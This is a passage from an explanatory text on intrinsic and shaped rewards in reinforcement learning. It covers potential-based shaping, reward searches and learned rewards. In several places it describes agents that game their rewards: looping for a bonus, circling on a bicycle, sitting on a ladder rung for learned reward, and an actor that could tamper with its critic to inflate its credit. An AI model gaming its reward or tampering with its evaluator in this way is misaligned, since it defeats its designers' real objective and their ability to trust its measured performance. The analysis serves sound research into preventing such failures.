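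Suppose the workshop robot uses three rules in sequence. The first takes it from the dock to the corridor, the second takes it from the corridor to the store, and the third has it pick up a can worth 10. Each rule starts with a strength of 20 and, when it acts, gives a tenth of its strength to the rule before it. The first rule's tenth leaves the system because no rule came before it.

| After run | Dock rule | Corridor rule | Store rule |
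|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| 2 | 20 | 20.8 | 35.2 |
| 3 | 20.08 | 22.24 | 41.68 |

On the first run, only the store rule gains strength. On the second, it passes 2.8 instead of 2 to the corridor rule, which then gains too. By the third run, the dock rule has also begun to gain. The strengths eventually settle at 100, where each rule gives up 10 and receives 10 on every run. The amounts passed between rules change exactly as estimates do in the temporal-difference update with a step size of 0.1 and no discounting.

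A payment works like a reward for the rule that receives it, but it adds nothing to the agent's total because another rule pays it. Only the 10 for the can comes from outside, so a designer who added these payments to the agent's payoff would count the same can several times. Hunger, aspiration and the penalty for thinking, by contrast, do change the agent's total.

In the bucket brigade, a useless rule could collect payments by triggering a useful rule that would have acted anyway, and this weakness proved hard to fix. If such a parasite shares the corridor rule's payment equally with the dock rule, the dock rule's income falls from 10 to 5, and a rule that sends the robot somewhere worth only 6 could displace it. The rules could avoid this by selecting which rules to pay, but that is hard for such simple rules to do. A rival school of classifier systems dropped payments and tested whole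 sets of rules against each other, which made it harder to learn while acting.

Dividing credit fairly among an agent's parts requires knowing what would have happened if some of them had been missing. Suppose two parts of the robot each detect the same can, and either alone would have been enough to fetch it. If each part's credit is the loss from removing it, both get nothing. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory that averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could join, gives each of them 5. Both calculations need outcomes for combinations of parts that the agent never tried. An agent that experiences each situation only once can't rerun it, so it needs a model to estimate those outcomes.

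Many learning systems have one part that predicts and another that acts. In *actor-critic* methods, the critic learns to estimate the return, and the actor gets credit when an action raises that estimate. This works only if the actor can't tamper with the critic, since it could otherwise earn credit by making the critic overestimate the return. Keeping the two separate makes it harder to focus the critic's limited computing time on the predictions that matter for action, because any channel that identifies those predictions also gives the actor some influence over the critic.

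An agent can learn without a separate predictor. Some policy-gradient methods give every recent action a share of each reward, with smaller shares for older actions. Many of these shares go to actions that made no difference, but the errors average out if similar situations come up often enough. An agent that rarely meets the same situation twice needs a model more, so it has more reason to protect its predictor from the part that chooses actions.

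## When does an internal reward change which behaviour is best?

Hunger, aspiration and the penalty for thinking all change an agent's total reward, but not necessarily which behaviour is best. If an internal reward adds the same amount to every policy's return, the policies keep their order. The best behaviour changes only when the internal reward adds more to a worse policy than to the best one, and the extra exceeds the external reward lost by switching.

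A task with three places, A, B and a goal, shows how this can happen. The agent starts at A and can go only to B. From B it can go back to A or to the goal, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal has a return of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and looping between A and B forever has a return of 0. To help the agent learn the route, the designer adds a bonus of 1 each time it enters B. Going straight to the goal now has a return of 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. Looping earns the bonus on every second step, so its return is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, which makes looping the best policy.

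A bonus of w makes finishing worth 3.6 + w and looping worth 5.26w, so looping is the better policy only when w exceeds about 0.84. To calculate this limit, the designer would have to know the task well enough to solve it.

Agents have learned such loops in practice. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for driving towards a goal, but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on reward shaping.

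### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of bonus that can't cause this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and the agent receives an extra reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, the task has exactly the same best policies with or without the extra reward, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

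To prove this, take any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted extra rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens at every later state, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. In a task that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, because the calculation holds for every policy.

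In the example, let B have a potential of 1 and the other places a potential of 0. Entering B now gives a reward of 0.9, and leaving it gives −1. Finishing is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 3.6, the same as without any bonus. Each loop is worth 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by going round again, even though it still gets a reward for entering B.

Tasks that end need one more condition, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) must not depend on the agent's choices, and designers usually ensure this by giving every final state a potential of 0. Suppose B also led to a dead end that finished the run, gave no external reward and had a potential of 5. Going there from B would give a total reward of 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5, while going to the goal would give 4 − 1 = 3. The agent would choose the dead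 end because the run stops before a later step can subtract that state's potential.

Since potentials don't change the best policy, their purpose is to help the agent find it sooner. Ng and colleagues suggested using the best achievable return from each state as its potential. In the example, this is 3.6 for A and 4 for B. Going from A to B then earns 0.9 × 4 − 3.6 = 0, going on to the goal earns 4 − 4 = 0, and turning back earns 0.9 × 3.6 − 4 = −0.76. The agent learns that turning back is a mistake without having to reach the goal first. A designer who knew these values wouldn't need a learner, but a rough guess can also help. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent had to cross a grid where each move succeeded 80 per cent of the time. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. They reported that potentials of this kind can reduce learning time substantially.

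In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a Q-learner can get the same help without extra reward by starting its estimates at the potentials. It then makes the same updates as a learner that starts at zero and receives the shaping reward. The two behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as greedy agents do. The proof covers learners that keep a table of estimates, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it extends to neural networks.

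### Internal rewards that fit the theorem, or nearly do

The match between a fixed aspiration level ρ and high starting estimates is a case of Wiewiora's result. If every state has the potential ρ/(1 − γ), the shaping reward is −ρ at every step, which is equivalent to subtracting the aspiration level. A fixed aspiration therefore can't change which policy is best in a task without a final state, but it can in a task that ends, because finishing early avoids further deductions.

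Keramati and Gutkin's reward for satisfying a bodily need is close to a potential-based shaping reward, which doesn't change which behaviour is best. If the potential is minus the drive, their reward equals the shaping reward minus a penalty of (1 − γ) times the new drive, or 1 per cent of the new drive when γ = 0.99. Only this penalty can change the best behaviour.

Most other internal rewards don't have this form, and Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form is safe in general. Their result concerns bonuses that depend only on the state, the action and the next state. If such a bonus isn't potential-based, then for some combination of transition probabilities and external rewards it will make a worse policy look best. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also harmless, but that adds no guidance.)

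The result still allows other bonuses to be harmless in some tasks. A plain bonus of 0.5 for entering B is harmless when the goal reward is 4, because finishing is worth 4.1 and looping 2.63. If the goal reward is 2, finishing is worth 2.3 and looping, still worth 2.63, is better. A designer who knows the task can therefore use bonuses that would be unsafe in other tasks. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies all the reward changes that preserve the best policies of a given task.

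### Bonuses that depend on history

Another reason the original theorem does not cover curiosity rewards is that it assumes the same move always earns the same bonus, whereas curiosity rewards change as the agent explores and learns.

A bonus that fades may do less damage than a constant one, but it can still change the best policy. Suppose the agent gets w/√N on its Nth visit to B. It should go straight to the goal if w = 1, but if w = 2 it should loop four times first, until the next bonus is too small to justify the delay. Looping lowers its external return from 3.6 to 1.55. The agent wastes this time only once if the visit counts carry over to later runs, but in every run if the counts restart, as they do with some exploration bonuses.

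The theorem extends to potentials that depend on more than the current state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses potentials that depend on all the states visited so far, and the terms cancel as before. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko proved that potentials may also change over time, as long as the agent uses the same value for a state's potential when it arrives in that state and when it leaves.

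Novelty can easily break this proviso. Suppose B's novelty serves as its potential, and falls from 2 to 1 while the agent looks around. The agent collects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on arrival but gives back only 1 on departure, discounted to 0.9, so it gains 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9 on the round trip. Many learners also store old steps and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma shows that updating only the new state's potential in a stored step, and not the old state's, breaks the cancellation. Updating both preserves it, but then the learner's target changes whenever the potential does.

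Bahrpeyma cautions that the guarantee depends on what the task's state includes. If a potential depends on visit counts, the best policy stays the same in a task whose state includes those counts. If it depends on the learner's own network weights, the state would have to include the weights as well. A proof about this much larger task doesn't establish that the best policies of the original task are unchanged.

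### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Designers usually start with a bonus and have no potential function for it. A 2015 attempt to convert any bonus into potentials failed. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a later proof that the method preserved the best choice only for the first action of a run.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simpler method. The agent receives its internal rewards until the last step of the run, when it loses their total, adjusted for discounting. In the example, an agent that enters B gets 1, and on reaching the goal it loses 1/0.9 = 1.11. Its return is 1 + 0.9 × (4 − 1.11) = 3.6. If it loops once, it collects a second bonus but loses 2.48 at the end, and its return is 2.92, the same as with no bonus.

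The proof assumes that the bonus at each step doesn't depend on what the agent does later. Visit counts, prediction error and random network distillation satisfy this, but Forbes and colleagues say that most empowerment rewards don't. The run also has to end, since the agent could otherwise loop forever and never reach the deduction.

A deduction at the end creates practical problems. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step of a 640-step run takes a deduction of about 615. The agent may also learn at first that the end of a run is bad, even though the goal is there. Forbes and colleagues reduce the second problem by subtracting the average bonus at each step, which makes the expected deduction zero. They also generalise the method so that each bonus can be deducted at any later time, or in parts, as long as the whole bonus is deducted exactly once. They prove that every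 potential-based reward that preserves the best policies can be written in this form.

The methods were tested in a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1 within 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where n was how many times the agent had visited its current position during that run. The table shows the average number of steps per run at the end of training, so lower is better.

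| Reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, average subtracted | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, average subtracted | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 36.2 | 634.5 | 35.7 |
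| Repaid after 1 step, average subtracted | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

The paper's formula for when waiting is worthwhile explains the second row. An agent next to the goal gains by waiting one step if α/(n + 1) is greater than 1 − γ. In the first setting this never happens, because 0.005/(n + 1) is always below 0.01. In the second, the agent gains by waiting on the first two visits to a position, and in the third, on the first three. As expected, the agents with a plain bonus took about 25 steps longer than the best agents in those two settings. Taking back the bonus after 10 steps removed nearly all of the delay and also shortened training. In the third setting, the agent with the plain bonus needed 6.07 million steps to learn the task, while the two agents whose bonus was taken back after 10 steps needed about 1.2 million.

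All six methods of repayment preserve the best policy, but the theorem does not guarantee that an agent will learn it. The table shows that in the second setting, the agent almost always ran out of time with two of the methods. The agent that repaid after one step failed at α = 0.02 and did very well at α = 0.025, which looks more like luck than an effect of α. Each figure appears to come from a single training run with 16 parallel processes, so small differences between methods mean little.

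A bonus that is later subtracted in full would be worthless to an agent that could predict its whole future, so it can guide an agent only while the agent's estimates are wrong. Forbes and colleagues accept this, and see an advantage in subtracting the bonus late because the agent takes longer to learn that the bonus is worth nothing. But if the agent takes too long, it may still be pursuing the bonus when training stops.

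### Limiting what a bonus may cost

A designer can instead reduce the mixing weight. In one method that Forbes and colleagues describe, the weight falls gradually to zero, so the agent finishes training on external reward alone. This restores the original task, but the agent gets no guidance late in training, even if it still needs some.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, adjust the balance according to what the bonus costs. They train one policy on external reward alone and another on the mixture. The two take turns, with one acting while the other learns from what happens. The mixed policy maximises

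(1 + α)e + i

where α is now a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts. If the mixed policy earns less external reward than the other policy, α rises and the internal reward counts for less. When the bonus costs nothing, α can fall again.

In the looping example, finishing is worth (1 + α) × 3.6 + 1 and looping is still worth 5.26, so the agent prefers to finish once α passes about 0.18. This is the same limit as before, because dividing a bonus of 1 by 1.18 gives 0.84. But the algorithm finds it by trial and error, so the designer doesn't have to solve the task.

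The method works best when comparing the two policies' external rewards is informative. If neither policy has found any external reward, they tie at zero and the bonus keeps its influence, which is useful because the agent still has to explore. But if the external policy has settled on a poor route, the mixed policy only has to do as well as that route. Forbes and colleagues object that adjusting the weight this way doesn't generally guarantee that the best policies stay the same, and that it requires additional networks and settings. Their own method avoids both problems but works only if runs end and the bonus doesn't depend on later actions.

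### Treating means as ends

The looping agent went wrong because it got a reward for reaching B, which was only a means to the goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that in some environments even a very small reward of this kind does serious harm.

The example has three states and two actions, *move* and *stay*. The *common state* has a reward of 0, the *instrumental goal* has a reward of −1, and the *terminal goal* has a large reward M. From the common state, *move* reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. From the instrumental goal, *move* always leads to the terminal goal, after which the agent returns to the common state. The agent can stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely, but not at the terminal goal.

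The measure of success is the average reward per step, with no discounting. Suppose M = 20 and ε = 1/15. An agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It therefore earns an average of 19 every 17 steps, or 1.12 per step. The worst policy is to stay at the instrumental goal, which earns −1 per step.

Marklund and colleagues then replace the true reward r with a proxy reward r̂ that includes some of each state's value:

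r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

Here V is the state's value under the best policy, which is how much more total reward the agent can expect from that state than it would earn at the average rate. The *degree of conflation*, β, is a number between 0 and 1. The full definition also allows r̂ to be rescaled or shifted by a constant, since neither affects which policy is best. If the common state's value is set to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 16.8 even though its reward is −1, because a reward of 20 is one step away.

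| β | Proxy reward per step for staying at the instrumental goal | Proxy reward per step for always moving | True reward per step of the policy that the proxy favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.55 | 1.31 | −1 |

The best policy under the proxy switches from the best possible behaviour to the worst at a β of about 0.13. If M is 1,000 and ε is 0.001, the switch comes at about 0.002. Conflation adds roughly βM to the reward at the instrumental goal, which the agent can collect at every step. The terminal goal yields only about εM per step because the agent rarely reaches it. Once β is well above ε, the agent therefore earns more under the proxy by staying at the instrumental goal.

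According to the theorem, for any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof shows that M > 9/β² and ε < β/3 are sufficient.

The theorem shows that, for any given degree of conflation, there is some version of the example in which it is disastrous. It doesn't follow that a small amount of conflation is disastrous in every environment, or even in this one at other settings, as the second row of the table shows. The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the exact best policy for the proxy, that the true task has only one best policy, and that reward and value don't already rank policies identically. Marklund and colleagues proved it only for this three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can't often revisit the states with high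 reward, but can easily return to valuable states whose own reward is well below average.

The shaping theorem explains the flaw in the proxy, which adds the value of the agent's current state but never subtracts it. If the designer used V as a potential instead, staying at the instrumental goal would add nothing, because the agent would leave and enter states of equal value. It would earn −1 per step, as it should. Around the full cycle, the gains and losses in potential would cancel.

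Designers add rewards for means deliberately to speed up learning, but such rewards can also arise unintentionally when a system learns its reward from human choices. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person shown two short paths that both stop before the treasure will prefer the one that leads towards it. The standard method assumes that people judge a path only by the rewards along it, so it treats the squares near the treasure as rewarding in themselves. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, given unlimited data and comparisons between single steps from the same state that link all the states together. This is conflation with β = 1, which produces the worst policy in the three-state example with ε = 1/15 for any M above about 1.08.

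Some evidence of this comes from outside the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting learned reward without making progress. In Private Eye, an agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window without catching the suspect. These cases fit the theory, though the learned rewards were not an exact mixture of reward and value, which the theorem requires.

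Whether an internal reward changes which behaviour is best depends largely on whether the agent can keep collecting it for the same means to an end. A novelty bonus based on visit counts runs out if the agent stays in one place. But a robot rewarded at every step for having a full battery could do best by never leaving the dock. Rewarding increases in charge, with a matching penalty for decreases, would still encourage the robot to recharge but wouldn't reward it for staying docked once the battery is full.

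## Why give an agent rewards that differ from its designer's goal?

The shaping theorem gives conditions under which added rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. Many agents never find that policy, because they live too briefly or see too little of their surroundings. A reward that changes the optimal policy may still improve how such an agent behaves, so the designer may do better to give the agent a goal different from their own.

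### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a search problem. It starts with a particular learning agent, a set of reward functions the agent could learn from, and a distribution of environments it might be born into. A *fitness function* F gives a score to the whole history h of the agent's life. For an animal, F stands for reproductive success, and for a machine it is the designer's objective. The optimal reward function is

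r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

The expectation is over the environments and over the lives that an agent learning from r would lead in them.

The agent learns from r alone, using its usual algorithm, and only the outer search uses F. One obvious candidate for r is the *fitness-based reward*, which translates F directly into a reward, such as 1 for each can if F counts cans. The set of candidates always includes this reward, so the optimal reward can't score lower. Experiments have to establish whether the optimal reward scores higher, and why.

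In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal raised its fitness by 1. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Some other rewards made the agent drink far more often, but then it ate too little.

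A Q-learner can learn that water is valuable without this penalty, but it learns faster with it. The reward can include the value of water because water helps in every environment, but the agent has to learn where the water is again in each lifetime.

### Boxes and worms

In 2010 Singh and colleagues developed the argument with two experiments. The first experiment placed two boxes in randomly chosen corners of the same kind of grid. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stood half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat at once or the food escaped. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers measured fitness by the number of times the agent ate.

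In one version the agent lived for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. In the other it lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes were empty for the first half. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions based on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. These were the best ones:

| Agent | Boxes | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten | Both open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
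| Has just eaten | One open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry | One half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | Both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry | One open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry | Both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In both versions, a hungry agent gets more reward when a box is half-open than in any other state, so it learns to open boxes for their own sake. When the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps, this behavior looks like play. But the agent learns how to reach and open the boxes, so it can eat regularly as soon as food appears. An agent with the fitness-based reward has to start learning when the food appears.

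The best reward also made the agent run back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer. Agents with the best fitness-based reward instead mostly waited beside one box. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability to make running between the boxes better. The experiment therefore shows that a search can find such a reward, but not that similar opportunities are common.

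The second experiment used a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent could see a worm only when standing on it. It learned a model of the grid from experience and planned with that model, on the false assumption that its current observation told it everything relevant. Its reward was

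β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. An action last taken two steps ago earns 0.5 on the second term, and one last taken fifty steps ago earns 0.98. This term is internal by the dependence test, because it depends on the agent's memory. Unlike a bonus based on visit counts, it recovers when the agent stays away.

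| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The fitness-based agent got stuck because its model predicted worms where it had found one before, and it did worse than random movement. A potential-based bonus couldn't have helped, since this kind of shaping leaves the best plan unchanged, and the plan that got the agent stuck was the best one under its model. The recency term overrode that plan and kept the agent searching the corridors.

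Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp computational distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. The same search produced rewards for eating, which raises fitness directly, and for opening boxes, which raises it only through later meals. Even eating is only a predictor of an animal's reproductive success. This is a good argument against sorting rewards into two kinds by their evolutionary purpose, but it doesn't affect the dependence test.

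### Compensating for an agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute these gains to the agent's limits. They conjecture that an ideal agent, able to follow any rule for turning its history into actions, would maximise the designer's objective directly, so no other reward could improve on it. This nearly follows from the definition of an ideal agent. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels had made a similar argument about evolution. In a passage that Singh and colleagues quote, they say that an agent that fully understands its world would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants, while one that doesn't benefits from also valuing food and sex.

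Sorg and colleagues first tested an agent that could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. They used the worm grid again but let the agent see the worm. From the worst position, the agent needs to look 8 steps ahead to foresee a meal. If it can look only 3 steps ahead and the worm is 6 steps away, every plan earns 0 under the designer's reward, so the agent moves at random. The recency term favours actions the agent hasn't taken lately, so it explores systematically until the worm is within 3 steps.

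They searched for the best weights at every planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the agent doesn't plan, so no reward could help. At depth 8 or more, the designer's reward was the best. At the depths between, the internal reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two or more extra steps of planning. A planner that checks every sequence of the agent's five actions would have to check 25 times as many sequences to plan two steps further.

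Another test limited what the agent could model. Worms appeared alternately in the two right-hand corners of a grid, with a dark room two squares long between them. The agent's location sensor gave the same reading on both dark squares, and one move in ten went wrong. The agent's model treated the room as a single place and predicted that the agent would sometimes come out on the far side. When food was its only reward, the agent kept entering the room and leaving on the side it had entered from.

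The search could combine the reward for food with a term for the model's error and another for rarely tried actions. The best weights were 0.267 for food, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for rarely tried actions. This agent therefore did best when it was penalised for prediction error, which curiosity rewards usually encourage. The error term averages signed errors over time, so errors due to chance tend to cancel, while errors from a wrong model persist. The agent also gets a small bonus for rarely tried actions because its model starts out wrong everywhere, and an agent that only avoided error would never collect the data to improve the model.

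A second grid replaced the dark room with a fan that blew the agent away from the worm. The agent's model couldn't represent the fan either. The table shows the worms eaten per step.

| Reward or agent | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| No reward (random movement) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Food only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best weights for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best weights for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
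| Best agent that avoids the difficult squares | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

With the best weights, the agent took the longer route and performed nearly as well as the best agent that avoids the difficult squares. The weights also worked well when Sorg and colleagues swapped them between the grids. This was a mild test, because both grids require the same solution.

The internal reward makes up for a particular weakness, so it may become a handicap once that weakness is gone. With the weights that work best when the agent can't see the worm, eating a worm is worth 0.147, while an action the agent hasn't taken for a long time is worth up to 0.989. An agent that could maximise this payoff perfectly would give up several worms for a little more variety in its movements. A designer who improves the agent's sensors or planning would therefore need to search for a new reward.

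### Learning the reward by gradient

Trying every reward function is feasible only when a few numbers define it. (Dubey and colleagues, and later Petrowski and Gašić in their study of pain beliefs, searched for their weights in this way.) Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, introduced a method that adjusts a neural network's worth of reward parameters while the agent learns. The policy has parameters θ and the internal reward has parameters η. Each round makes two updates:

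θ′ = θ + α × gradient of the combined return with respect to θ

η′ = η + β × gradient of the external return with respect to η

Here α and β are step sizes. The policy learns from both kinds of reward, while the internal reward changes only to raise the external return. The method computes the gradient for η with the chain rule, multiplying the effect of η on θ′ by the effect of θ′ on the external return. Suppose that one more unit of internal reward for an action would have raised θ′ by 0.025, and that the external return rises by 2 for each unit of θ′. The extra unit would have added about 0.05 to the external return, so the method increases the internal reward for that action.

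Zheng and colleagues added this method to a standard learner on 15 Atari games. It improved the score on all 15, and by more than 10 per cent on nine. However, they chose the best of several settings for each game and left the standard learner on its default settings, which favours the new method. Their test on five simulated robot bodies is fairer because they used the same settings for every body. When external reward arrived only every 20 steps, the learned reward helped on four bodies and hurt on the fifth, a four-legged one called Ant.

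They also trained policies on the learned reward alone. Compared with policies trained on both rewards, these did about as well on three bodies, better on one and worse on another, so the learned reward must have captured much of the information in the external reward. Nothing guarantees that such a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, and Bahrpeyma notes that no theorem shows this for a related method that learns the weights of shaping rewards. The designer therefore has to rely on the measured external return.

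*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) extended the method from one agent to many lifetimes. Each agent began with a random policy and learned only from the internal reward, the only thing passed on from earlier agents. The reward network could read the agent's whole history, including the external rewards it had earned in previous runs. A second network estimated how much external reward the agent would earn in the rest of its life, because following the effect of η through thousands of policy updates would have taken too much computation.

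In one grid world, the agent had 200 runs to find a hidden goal that stayed in the same place for the agent's whole life. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight back there. A count-based bonus kept encouraging the agent to explore when exploring was no longer useful.

In another world, the agent could collect three objects whose values were fixed for each life. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led the agent to try A and C in its first runs, then choose the better of the two, and to avoid B throughout. When the values of A and C instead swapped every 250 runs, the learned reward began to penalise the agent's current habit a few runs before each swap, so the agent adapted faster. Curiosity and caution both emerged without anyone writing a formula for them, but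 the worlds were small and the later agents faced the same kinds of task.

The learned reward also helped new agents with bodies or algorithms that Zheng and colleagues had not used when training it. These were agents with reversed movement controls, agents that could also move diagonally, and a Q-learner. RL², which passes on a policy instead of a reward, did better with the original controls but poorly with reversed ones. A policy specifies which actions to take, so it fails when those actions have new effects. The learned reward depended on changes in the agent's state, such as reaching an object, so it still applied when the controls changed.

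Recent work often searches for rewards written as programs. In *READY*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose and improve reward functions for agents that learn to design optimisation algorithms. They run searches on several tasks in parallel so that the searches can share results. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a similar search for rewards that train agents to imitate an expert, and scores each reward by how closely the trained agent's behaviour matches the expert's. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), the internal reward measures how interesting a new mathematical object is, and an evolutionary search looks for the measure that leads to the most external reward in the long run.

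### Costs and failures of the search

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested whether a reward found by search works on a task the search had not used. Each candidate rewarded an agent in a grid world for satisfying four needs, which were to see a new view, pick something up, drop something, and open or close a door or box. Each need had a weight, an amount of relief and a rate at which it returned, twelve numbers in all. Metoyer compared 120 random candidates with 120 from an adaptive search, which draws new candidates close to earlier successes, and published the plan before starting. The table shows the average success rate over all of training, with 20 runs for each figure.

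| Reward added to the task reward | Search task 1 | Search task 2 | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Novelty within each run | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Best from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Best from adaptive search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

Both searched rewards carried over to the new task, but the hand-designed reward did better there. It rewarded exploration, pickups and door openings, but on that task the only pickup and door that counted were a key and the locked door. It therefore contained information about the solution that the searched rewards lacked. On the second search task, where it had no such information, it did much worse than they did. Metoyer suggests that the adaptive reward did less well on the new task because it rewarded only one door opening per run, and the agent may have received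 that reward for a door that didn't matter. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

A much smaller change to the environment hurt performance more. Metoyer retrained agents on the first search task with one extra action, which reset all four needs and so gave the agent the reward for satisfying them. The success rate under the adaptive reward fell from 0.829 to 0.136. The search had never included this action, so it could not rule out rewards that would make the action attractive.

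The top scores in a search can also be too high. The three best candidates from the adaptive search initially scored between 0.68 and 0.71, but only between 0.50 and 0.60 when Metoyer retested them with new random seeds. Some of their original advantage was probably luck, which is likely whenever a designer picks the highest of many noisy scores. Retesting the finalists, as Metoyer did, is an easy precaution.

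The search also requires a lot of computation. It took 1,560 training runs of about 2 million steps each, or 3.1 billion steps in total, while each agent in the final comparison trained for only 2 million. A designer with a single task might do better to use that computation for a longer training run or a better planner. The search is easier to justify if many agents will use the result, as the members of a species use the rewards they inherit. The 2018 method of Zheng and colleagues largely avoids this problem by learning the reward during a single agent's training, but it can't learn from the lifetimes of many agents.

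All these searches also need a score for the designer's objective. A learned reward can guide the agent more often than the score, but it adds no information about what the designer wants. If the workshop's owner wants cans delivered without damage and the score only counts cans, the search will favour the reward that leads to the most cans being delivered, even if some are dented.

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tries to evolve reward functions without explicitly scoring the creatures that use them. Simulated creatures inherit the weights of their reward function from their mothers, along with an expectation of how much reward each part of it will bring. They adjust the weights based on their own experience and pass the new ones on, and those that behave badly tend to die. Bailey reports that the population gave up a harmful behaviour that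 its rewards had at first encouraged, and responded appropriately to new objects.

This approach suits the study of animals, for which nobody can write down a complete measure of success. It helps a designer less, because the rewards that emerge are those that help a population survive. To breed robots that fetch cans, the designer would have to make their survival depend on fetching cans, which again requires measuring how well they fetch them.

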